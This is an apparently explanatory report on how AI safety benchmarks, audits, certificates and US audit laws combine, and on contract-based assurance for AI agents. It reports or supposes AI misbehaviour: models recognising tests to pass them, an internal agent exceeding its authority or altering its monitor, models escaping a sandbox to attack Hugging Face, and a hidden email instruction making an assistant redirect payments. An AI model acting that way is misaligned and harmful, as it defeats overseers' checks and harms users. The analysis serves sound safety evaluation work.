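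That one answer could still matter more than all the hateful ones, so the developer also needs a measure of severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those have a principled basis for their thresholds. In its guidance on designing evaluations, Anthropic asks for a rubric that shows which cases are more severe. The adjustment is also less useful for deliberate attacks than for everyday misuse, because an attacker can try again after a refusal.

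### How an average hides a failure

Developers that combine benchmarks often want one overall score, and the obvious way to get one is to average the results. The table shows three invented models that all average 80 out of 100, where a higher score means a safer model.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 80 | 95 | 85 |
| Cyber offence | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful manipulation | 80 | 95 | 75 |
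| Loss of control | 80 | 35 | Not tested |
| Average of tested categories | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Worst category | 80 | 35 | Unknown |

Model B fails badly on loss of control, and nobody has tested Model C for it. Reporting each model's worst category reveals Model B's failure, but it reveals the gap in Model C's testing only if the developer treats a missing result as unknown. If the developer leaves out the missing result, Model C's worst category is manipulation, where it scores a respectable 75.

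Averaging over questions can hide failure in a small category more than averaging over categories does. If a pool contains 1,000 questions on hallucination and 10 on loss of control, a model that passes every hallucination question and fails every loss-of-control question scores 99%.

*Boiling the Frog* contains a real example of the problem. Bisconti and colleagues gave nine models a series of office tasks that began harmlessly and later included a risky request, then checked whether the agent had left any file in an unsafe state. The attacks succeeded 44.4% of the time overall, but 93.3% in loss-of-control scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, 20.5%, but every model's rate in the loss-of-control scenarios was at least 70%.

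*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website meant to make these choices visible. The site rates 18 models on the Code's four systemic risks, using 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. Models may have seen published questions during training, so the ratings count only their answers to reworded versions and to a longer scenario with a made-up employer, documents and conversation.

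Users of the site can switch between an average and a "worst case". If sᵢⱼ is a model's score on version j of item i, and there are N items, then:

worst case = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ sᵢⱼ

The site calculates a model's worst-case score by averaging its lowest score on each item. Models' worst-case scores are between 14 and 37 points below their ordinary averages. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 50 and 36, respectively. The averages don't show how much more easily a change of wording or setting can make the Llama model fail than the Gemma model.

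Part of the drop would occur even if no version were harder than the others. A model with an independent 10% chance of failing each of five versions would average 90 but have a worst-case score of about 59. The lower figure is still more relevant if the user is an attacker who can keep rephrasing a request until it works.

The site's "worst case" still averages across items and then across the four risks, so it is not the score for the worst category. In Emmerson and colleagues' overview, xAI scores 59.6 and the Chinese company Z.ai 59.3. Both score lowest on manipulation, where xAI gets 41.4 and Z.ai 48.1, so ranking them by their worst category would reverse their order.

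Seven of the nine companies on the site score lowest on manipulation, which is also the category where the test is least reliable. When a human checked a sample of the rewritten items, a third of those on manipulation no longer tested the same harm as the original, compared with 17% across all four risks. A developer that reports its worst category should therefore also report how reliable the test for that category is.

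Users can also choose how much a model's general capability lowers its combined score. If s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability out of 100 and w is the chosen weight, the combined score is s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w. A capable model with s = 80 and c = 50 beats a weaker one with s = 70 and c = 20 by 80 to 70 when w is 0, but loses by about 75 to 63 when w is 0.5. Both settings are defensible, and the penalty reflects the fact that a failure by a more capable model can do more damage. But a developer that publishes only the combined score has chosen the weight for its readers.

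Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to try the site. Twenty reported understanding what the score meant, but only ten reported understanding what it did not represent.

### One message or a whole conversation

Many benchmarks send a model one message and grade the reply. Anthropic calls this a single-turn evaluation, as opposed to a multi-turn one, in which the exchange continues. Even a very large pool of single-turn benchmarks can leave out every harm that takes several messages to bring about, such as the earlier example of a pathogen request spread over ten messages.

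Cisco, which sells security products for AI, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, single-turn attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks between 8% and 88%. The two tests ranked the models in different orders, and for eight models the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

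Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that most models did worse in longer conversations, but Amazon's three models did better. An attacker who can send many messages can always stop after one, so allowing more messages shouldn't make attacks less successful. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of attacks differed in content as well as length, in which case the gap between the scores doesn't measure the effect of length alone. A developer can't assume that either test makes the other unnecessary. Cisco also found that turning on one model's reasoning mode roughly halved its multi-turn failure rate, so even a multi-turn score may apply only to the settings the testers used.

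Anthropic made a similar case against single-prompt tests in a research paper on 13 November 2026. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one of the paper's examples. A user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner and asks a series of questions that each seem harmless. Together, the questions suggest that the user is preparing a romance scam.

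To catch this kind of misuse, Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point, so scores depend on conversation length. A model with a 2% chance of failing at each turn would fail about 18% of ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.98¹⁰), even if the user never became more persuasive. Developers can compare their results only if they also report how long the conversations were.

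The paper also criticises refusal rates, the usual score on single-turn benchmarks. A model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly, although a person in crisis may need sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. Measuring both would address the problem with the 24 agent benchmarks that can't distinguish a careful agent from a useless one.

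More realistic tests are also riskier to run. Ryan reports that after incidents in its own evaluations, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access. The pause was a sensible precaution, but it meant less evidence about how those models behave online.

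## What several audits and certificates attest together

Developers run many safety tests on their own models and have an interest in reading the results favourably. Outside reviewers should have less reason to do so. But each outside report covers one claim about one part of a company, so a developer can collect three clean reports from respected firms and still have a serious hazard that none of the firms examined.

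### Four things a reviewer can vouch for

| Review | What a clean result attests | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a working process for managing AI risk | The process missed a hazard or set a poor limit |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Specified security controls worked over a stated period | The model behaves dangerously on a secure server |
| Framework compliance review | The company did what its own safety framework promises | The framework promises too little |
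| Model evaluation | A particular model showed, or didn't show, certain behaviour under test | The model behaves differently in real use |

A certifier assessing a company under ISO/IEC 42001 reads its policies and risk assessments and interviews its staff. The certifier might confirm that the company assessed a chatbot's effects before release without sending the chatbot a message. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) point out that the standard applies to an organisation's management processes, not to the measured behaviour of its AI systems. All three work for Eticas, a firm that audits AI behaviour, so the distinction favours their business, but it is accurate.

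If a company promises to remove departing employees' access within a day, an accountant preparing a SOC 2 Type II report picks a sample of people who left during the period and checks when they lost access. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a single date. The Type II check is good evidence about who could reach the company's servers, but not about what the model tells its users.

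A framework compliance review, like the roughly annual one Anthropic promises, checks whether a company follows its own policy. If the policy omits persuasion, the company can do nothing about persuasion and still pass.

Model evaluators examine what the model does, but usually only for hazards they know how to test. An ISO certifier comes closer to checking whether all hazards were identified, because the standard requires a process for identifying risks. But the certifier checks that staff follow this process and doesn't repeat the search to see what they missed.

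### What the scope statement leaves out

A scope statement specifies what the reviewer examined. On an ISO certificate, it describes the activities, and often the sites, that the certificate covers. The company also keeps a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has chosen and its reasons for leaving out any of the controls listed in the standard.

A SOC 2 report has a longer description of the system, written by the company's managers. The accountant must examine security, and the company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The company can also "carve out" a supplier, such as its cloud provider, so that the accountant doesn't test that supplier's controls. The report may list controls that customers have to operate themselves. Companies usually share the full report only under a confidentiality agreement, so most people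 see a badge on a website with none of these details.

The scope of a model evaluation should include the model's exact version, the tools it could use, the safeguards that were on, and how long the testers had.

Consider an invented company that sells an assistant which reads a customer's email and pays invoices. It has three clean reports:

- An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier confirmed that the company assesses the risks of each new product.
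- An accountant confirmed that only authorised accounts could use the connections to the email and payment systems.
- An evaluator sent the model harmful requests in a chat window, and the model refused them.

A fraudster then emails a customer an invoice with a hidden instruction to send all future payments to a new bank account, and the assistant obeys. Everything in the three reports was true. The assistant was an authorised account, so it passed the accountant's test. The evaluator never gave the model an email or a way to pay anyone. The company had assessed the product's risks on schedule, but its assessment didn't include this one.

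Let P be the set of parts that a hazard involves, and let Sᵢ be the set of parts that review i examined working together. At least one review examined the parts together only if:

P ⊆ Sᵢ for some i

It is easy to mistake this for a weaker condition, that the reviews between them looked at every part:

P ⊆ S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ

Here P contains the model, the email connection and the payment connection. The evaluator examined the model and the accountant examined the two connections, so the weaker condition holds and the stronger one fails. The company could fix this by paying for one test of the complete assistant with a dummy bank account. It could also try to argue from the existing reports, but it would have to state what each reviewer assumed about the parts they did not examine.

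### Rules that call for outside review

In the United States, new rules on AI audits mostly address whether a developer keeps its promises and whether the auditor is independent. California's SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary commitment at the White House. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while some news reports called it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to Cato, each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, give an internal team the power to implement those controls, have an external auditor evaluate whether it has done both, and appoint an independent board committee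 to oversee the team and consider the auditor's reports.

The auditor has to judge whether controls are "robust", but Cato notes that it is unclear which agency or document would define that word. Each company picks its own auditor, who needs no government licence. Cato thinks the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke its public promise, which would give the commitment some force. But neither Cato's account nor NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* mentions a duty to check that a company has listed every serious hazard.

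The commitment is separate from the framework described in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). A June executive order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design that framework, under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release.

Illinois has gone further with a new law, SB 315, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described in July as the only AI law in the country that required third-party audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is formally called, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. The Act defines a large frontier developer much as California does.

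The Illinois auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which covers frameworks. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's method and the kind of information reviewed. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days, so outsiders should be able to see at least part of the audit's scope.

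Section 10 requires the framework to cover much the same topics as California's SB 53. But the section doesn't require the auditor to look for hazards that the framework omits, and the audit clause doesn't expressly require anyone to test a model.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the framework has to address. The harm must come from a single incident and involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

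- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

An Illinois audit would probably not cover a slow campaign of mass manipulation, although manipulation is one of the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice. A developer could therefore pass a strict Illinois audit without any controls against such a campaign.

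An auditor might still address completeness through Section 10, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer claimed that its list included every catastrophic risk while its staff knew of another, the auditor could report this as a breach. But the ban doesn't apply to reasonable statements made in good faith, and a careful developer would avoid making the claim.

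Unlike these schemes, California is regulating auditors before requiring audits of AI developers. The governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency considers the applicants' competence and independence. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary, and the law expressly doesn't require developers to hire these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a qualifying audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

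The second bill creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 unregistered people may not sell or conduct the audits the bill covers. A registered auditor must give the client a signed statement that the audit followed the law's rules. These requirements could make an auditor's statements more trustworthy, but they don't determine which hazards the auditor looks for.

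| Rule | Who must have a review | What the auditor checks against | Must anyone check that the hazard list is complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitment | The six signatories, voluntarily | The promised internal controls and team | Not in NPR's or Cato's account |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Section 10, including the developer's own framework | No |
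| California SB 813 | Nobody | Methods the auditor proposes when applying for designation | No |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Rules on the auditor's own conduct | Not in the legislature's digest |

More rules may follow. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft "Great American AI Act", which would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed verification organisations. Virginia has ordered a study of whether a similar scheme is feasible there. A legislature that wanted auditors to check completeness could require them to compare the developer's list of hazards with an outside list and report every serious hazard missing from the developer's. This wouldn't prove the list complete, but it would make auditors responsible for looking for omissions.

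### Why hire several reviewers

The best reason to use several reviewers is that no single firm can do everything well. An accountant can check access records but probably can't judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen. NPR reports that outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge and can think of new ways to test a system. In the email example, a specialist in hidden instructions might well have asked to test the assistant with a real inbox.

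Several reviewers can also make a favourable result more credible. If one depends on a developer's goodwill and another doesn't, agreement between them is stronger evidence than either report alone. Some evaluators publish their full reports, so customers, courts and other researchers can inspect the evidence. Cato adds that audits may find flaws in a company's process before anyone gets hurt, and may later help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident.

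Evaluators' accounts show how hard these benefits are to get in the time available. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release. It reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four business days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

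Hiring a second evaluator doesn't solve this if both have four days, because both may drop the same slow experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that companies can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power. He wants the law to require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The Illinois Act would help somewhat by giving auditors a right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work. But developers may restrict note-taking and copying, and a right to see documents doesn't guarantee auditors enough time with a model.

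Conflicts of interest are also common. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, whose AI tools it promotes to other companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases didn't address the potential conflict. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that its free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

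The new laws would treat such ties differently. Illinois bars an auditor if either side has a "financial interest" in the other but doesn't define the term, so it's unclear whether a commercial partnership like Accenture's would count. California's AB 1405 is broader. For the audits it covers, it rules out any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

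Complete independence may be unrealistic for now. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has campaigned for verification laws, says the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A developer can still choose reviewers whose ties differ and publish what those ties are.

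Giving evaluators more time and independence wouldn't fix the weak science of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, finds it very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says that researchers can't yet evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that moving from a model to a whole system or several agents adds sources of variation. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. A model that did this reliably could pass every test, however many evaluators the developer hired.

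Evaluations still have value. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current AI systems cheat on a task, they aren't doing so to pursue a long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, considers test results among the best evidence the industry has about safety, though he says it is hard to know at any moment whether they are sufficient.

### Reusing evidence without losing the gaps

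Each new audit takes money and staff time, so developers want to use the same evidence for several purposes. Lawmakers have encouraged this. SB 813 tells California's agency to accept, where practicable, reports prepared for "substantially similar requirements" if they also meet its own. In Illinois, a developer may be able to comply by following a federal law, if the state finds one with equivalent standards and audits.

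Safety engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. A company that certifies a braking controller for cars may want to sell a version for trains, but rail standards are different, and much of the existing evidence only partly fits them. The EU-funded OPENCOSS project (2011–2015) developed a common way to describe the requirements in car, rail and aviation standards, so that engineers could map them to one another, mark each match as full, partial or absent, and record why. A successor, AMASS (2016–2019), extended the work to systems that must meet safety and security requirements together.

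Both projects treated a partial match as unfinished work. The engineer can reuse the evidence, but has to record what the old evidence doesn't show and supply the rest. A hypothetical AI developer preparing for an Illinois audit might keep a record like this:

| Illinois requirement | Existing evidence | Match | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure unreleased model weights | SOC 2 report on production servers | Partial | Research servers that hold unreleased models |
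| Governance that ensures staff follow the framework | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Partial | Checks on the framework's own promises |
| Outside assessment of catastrophic risks | Biology evaluation | Partial | Cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Management of risks from internal use | None | Absent | A full assessment |

The last column shows the developer what work remains. Without it, three of the four requirements would appear to have evidence, and the developer might not look at them again. Each item should also include its date and model version, because a biology evaluation of last year's model may not apply to any current model.

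### The Eticas taxonomy

Galdon Clavell and colleagues have built something similar for AI audits, a taxonomy that maps 70 specific risks to 18 outside documents, including the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the MIT repository. The risks fall into ten categories, such as privacy and security. The researchers grade each mapping as exact, close, broader, narrower or related. An auditor can then test for a risk once and see which documents the result is relevant to.

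The worked example, leakage of personal information, uses published results for an early version of GPT-4 from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark. The testers put an email address into the model's context and measured how often the model revealed it. The model never did so when they asked without showing it an example. It revealed the address 51% of the time after they showed it one example of a model revealing an address, and 84% of the time after three.

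Eticas converts each rate to a severity score and grades the risk by the worst score, which gives this model an E, the lowest grade. Averaging the three rates would give 45% and hide both the model's good behaviour when asked directly and its near-total failure under slight pressure.

The taxonomy links this risk to seven of the 18 documents. Four of the matches are exact, two are close, and one, to a provision of the EU AI Act on attacks against confidentiality, is narrower. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that mapping the risk once provides evidence for all seven "at the conceptual level". A good score on leaked email addresses still wouldn't fully satisfy any of them. For ISO/IEC 42001, however, the taxonomy avoids exact matches between risks and controls, because a harm and an activity such as an impact assessment are different kinds of thing.

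Eticas also checked its own list against the 12 risk areas in NIST's guidance on generative AI. It found direct coverage of seven, partial coverage of four and none of intellectual property. It tells users to get a supplementary framework for copyright and patents rather than counting leaks of trade secrets as a weak match, a policy it calls "named gaps over weak matches". It also names gaps within a single risk. Its current entry on leaked information lists four ways a leak can happen and has tests for two, so readers can see that the other two have none.

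For AI agents, the taxonomy's mapping shows no match in ISO/IEC 42001 and only a weak one in the EU AI Act. A company could therefore hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still need separate evidence about its agents. But at least one blank in the mapping is questionable. It shows no match between the agent category and the MIT repository, although the category includes failures among several agents and the repository has a subdomain for multi-agent risks.

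Most of the testing and grading method remains private. Eticas publishes 32 of the 70 risks, but it gives full test details and severity thresholds only for its worked example. It has run the complete process on real measurements in only two of the ten categories. Another auditor could use the same risk names and still grade the same model differently. A developer with reports from both could match the headings but couldn't assume that the two firms meant the same thing by a B.

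## Mismatched scopes and assumptions between sources

The same name for a risk can mean different things to two auditors, or in two policies, even if one company wrote both. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its Frontier Governance Framework both define severe harm and both have provisions on AI models used inside the company. But each provision has conditions on the size of the harm, the kind of model and where it runs. Neither document covers a hazard that meets only some of the conditions in each, even though both mention it.

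### Two definitions of severe harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it reaches thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI set the threshold that high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Its Frontier Governance Framework uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

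| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in one incident |
| Models | Any deployment that could plausibly reach a new capability threshold | Models that meet legal definitions, which depend on computing power |
| Internal use | Significant agents that substantially advance what AI can do | "In some cases", for risks from getting around oversight |
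| Harmful manipulation | Left out | Included |
| Review | "Periodically" | At least every 12 months |

Suppose an agent that OpenAI uses only internally introduces a fault by mistake into software that hospitals rely on, and 200 patients die. The agent did not hide anything or evade oversight. The Preparedness Framework applies to significant internal agents, but its threshold is thousands of deaths. The Frontier Governance Framework's threshold is low enough to include 200 deaths, but its provisions on internal use concern models that get around oversight.

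Small differences in wording can also leave gaps. An attack that killed 40 people and gravely injured 900 would meet neither figure, because the newer document counts only deaths. The same attack would qualify under the Illinois Act, which also counts serious injuries. Thousands of small frauds that cost victims $50 billion in total would meet neither figure, because no single fraud comes close to $1 billion.

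These gaps are in the documents and may not exist in OpenAI's practice. The company writes that its wider safety work addresses many harms below the older framework's threshold. In the newer definition, severe harm "includes" harm at the stated figures, so smaller harms could also count. But a developer that copied both texts would have no commitment that clearly applied to the hospital case.

### Computing power, products and dates

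The Frontier Governance Framework applies only to models above California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations or within the EU's definition, which presumes systemic risk above 10^25. A specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations would probably fall outside both. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on computing power, but 500 deaths would fall below its definition of severe harm. If the biology model's misuse could kill that many people, probably neither framework would cover the risk.

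Another mismatch is between a model and the product built around it. The Preparedness Framework calls for capability tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available supporting software. These tests are a sensible way to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, but they reveal little about how the finished product will behave. OpenAI also expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse existing ones. It requires a new assessment when a significant change in deployment conditions makes the old reports inapplicable, but someone has to notice the change. If an outside company connects the model to the pumps in a water plant, OpenAI may not know, and the outside company may believe that OpenAI's tests covered such uses.

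Provisions also go out of date at different speeds. For its most capable models in the EU, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update each model's risk report. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, which makes sense only if customers stop using the old one. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, when OpenAI had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. OpenAI was still using the 2025 categories two months after it rated Astra Critical.

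A reference from one document to another can become outdated. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company governs deployment. If that appendix were rewritten, the newer document would describe a different process even though its own text hadn't changed.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Software engineers have a standard way to record such conditions, called an *assume–guarantee contract*. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, define it as a pair

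K = (A, G)

where A is a finite set of assumptions a₁, …, aₘ about a component's surroundings, and G is what the component guarantees. The component satisfies the contract if G is true whenever all the assumptions are:

a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ … ∧ aₘ ⇒ G

If even one assumption is false, the contract does not guarantee G, though the component might still behave well.

Now suppose a developer combines n components with contracts (A₁, G₁) to (Aₙ, Gₙ). Let E be the facts about the surroundings that someone has verified, and let S be the safety goal for the whole system. The combination is sound if:

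1. Each component satisfies its own contract.
2. Every assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from a fact in E.
3. The guarantees and the verified facts together imply the goal: G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ∧ E ⇒ S.

The second condition can appear to hold when two components' assumptions are circular. Suppose the team that builds a sandbox (a closed environment for running a model) assumes that a monitor will catch any attempt to break out, while the team that builds the monitor assumes that the sandbox will stop the model from tampering with the monitor. Each assumption matches the other team's guarantee. But each guarantee applies only if its own assumption is true, so if both components fail, both assumptions are false and neither component has violated its contract.

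The developer can remove the circularity by supporting one of the two guarantees with evidence that doesn't depend on the other, for example by testing the sandbox with the monitor switched off.

### The internal research agent

The invented developer with three sources and six hazards had no control for a research agent that exceeds its authority inside the company. Here are its sources as contracts:

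| Source | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer has released the model to outside customers | Controls against loss of control are in place |
| Refusal benchmark | Each harmful request arrives in one message | The model refuses it |
| Security certificate | The system runs on production servers | Only authorised accounts can get in |

None of the three assumptions holds for the research agent, because its developer hasn't released it, it works through long chains of its own actions, and it runs on research servers.

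The framework also depends on an assumption that isn't stated in any of the sources. It limits controls to released models, which makes sense only if an unreleased model can't do serious harm. The usual reason to believe this is that the model can't reach anything outside the company's research systems. But the benchmark doesn't cover networks, and the auditor examined only production servers. Nobody has checked whether the model can get out of the research systems, and none of the sources' guarantees implies that it can't.

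The developer could isolate the research servers and show that the isolation holds against an agent this capable. That would satisfy the missing assumption but not the third condition, because an isolated agent could still exceed its authority by deleting other researchers' experiments or altering the code that monitors it. The developer therefore also has to extend the framework's controls to internal agents or write new ones for them.

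### How ferry and car makers use contracts

McGeorge and Glomsrud work at DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. In their method, engineers make a separate argument for each component and for each link between a guarantee and the assumption that relies on it. If a supplier replaces a component, the engineers need to recheck only the arguments for that component and its links.

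In *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025), they describe using contracts on a ferry that steers itself. They first tried to write one argument for the whole vessel and found it impractical. It needed too many steps, and several companies shared responsibility without necessarily wanting to show one another the details of their work. So they wrote contracts for the main parts of the navigation system, which in outline are:

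| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour expected at that location | Predictions about obstacles, and data on the ferry itself |
| Motion planning | A valid route and safe distance; full data on obstacles and the ferry; the ferry goes where it is told | A next position that keeps the ferry safe |
| Positioning | A target position | The ferry moves there |
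| Company that deploys the ferry | – | A valid route and safe distance |

Most of the assumptions match a guarantee elsewhere in the table. The exception is the first, because no component can guarantee how other boats will behave. Someone has to verify that assumption by studying the local waters, and verify it again if the ferry moves to a harbour full of kayaks.

McGeorge and Glomsrud then look for risks by asking two questions. For each contract, they ask whether the guarantee could fail even though all its assumptions are true. For each link, they ask whether the assumption could be false even though the guarantee meant to support it is true. When a link fails, the engineers can improve the component that supplies the guarantee, or change the one that relies on it so that it assumes less. Either change may require companies to negotiate. An AI developer could ask the same two questions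 about its own sources without writing any formulas.

In their other example, the safety goal leaves something out. A robotaxi might satisfy all its own contracts, protecting its passengers and everyone near it on the road, and still block a fire engine. The city has to supply the missing constraint, which is to stay out of emergency lanes.

This is DNV's account of its own practice, and DNV sells this kind of work. The account includes no comparison showing that contracts find more hazards than other methods. McGeorge and Glomsrud accept that contracts alone are not enough to assess risk, because analysts also need a model of which part has the authority to do what. Contracts make assumptions easy to check once they are written down, but McGeorge and Glomsrud add that engineers can be sure the list is complete only if they know the technology very well, which they learn through the full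 assurance process.

Car makers have a similar rule for parts that a supplier develops before anyone knows which vehicle will use them. ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier of a microcontroller, for instance, writes down the safety requirements it expects the vehicle to place on the part and the surrounding conditions it assumes. The company that builds the part into a vehicle must then check those assumptions against the real design. If one is false, somebody has to change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

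A general-purpose AI model is also a part developed outside its final product, and its developer often can't predict what customers will connect it to. The car makers' rule would work for AI only if the developer's assumptions were specific enough to check. A car maker can measure whether the voltage stays within the range the supplier assumed, but couldn't check an assumption that drivers will "use the part responsibly".

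### Whether anyone can specify what an AI system will do

A serious objection is that a contract needs a precise guarantee, and developers may be unable to write one for something as unpredictable as a large AI model.

OpenAI's documents give the objection some support. Under the Preparedness Framework, safeguards for models at the High level must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, complains that this standard is very vague and doesn't make clear how much assurance is enough. The complaint is fair, because no outsider could tell from those words whether OpenAI had met the standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But the company acknowledges that it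 will be hard to make these safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

One reply is to write contracts for what the model's surroundings let it do, and leave the model's behaviour unspecified. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) develops this approach for AI agents. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps spending at €2,000 including fees, allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate, and requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10.

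Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to these terms. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. If the agent falls for a fraudulent email and tries to send the passport to a stranger, it can't produce a valid proof, so the Airlock doesn't send the passport. This check doesn't require detecting the fraud or determining what the agent intends.

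Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold throughout for any agent, including a malicious one, under explicit assumptions. Their proof starts with a state that meets the terms and shows that each permitted action preserves them. Each step relies only on earlier ones, so the argument isn't circular.

The result still depends on three things that the proof checker can't establish:

- The contract's records must match the world. If the hotel adds a charge that the booking system doesn't report, the family could spend more than €2,000 while the records show less.
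- The terms must be enough to protect what the family cares about. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that no contract specifies everything that matters to the people who sign it.
- The agent must be isolated, with no way to affect what the contract protects except through the Airlock.

This approach can apply even to hotel quality, which no formula defines. The two sides agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt that will rate each hotel, and they treat the rating as the truth. The contract therefore guarantees only a rating of 7, and the family may still hate the hotel.

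The objection holds for some guarantees but not others. A developer could write a precise contract under which its research agent never changes a file outside one folder. Nobody knows how to write such a contract to guarantee that the agent never misleads its supervisor, or that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. For those hazards the developer still needs tests, despite their limits. Even a precise contract gives little protection if the agent can get out of its sandbox.

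### The models that reached Hugging Face

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during testing, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of the models was unreleased. Anthropic also had incidents in its evaluations. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

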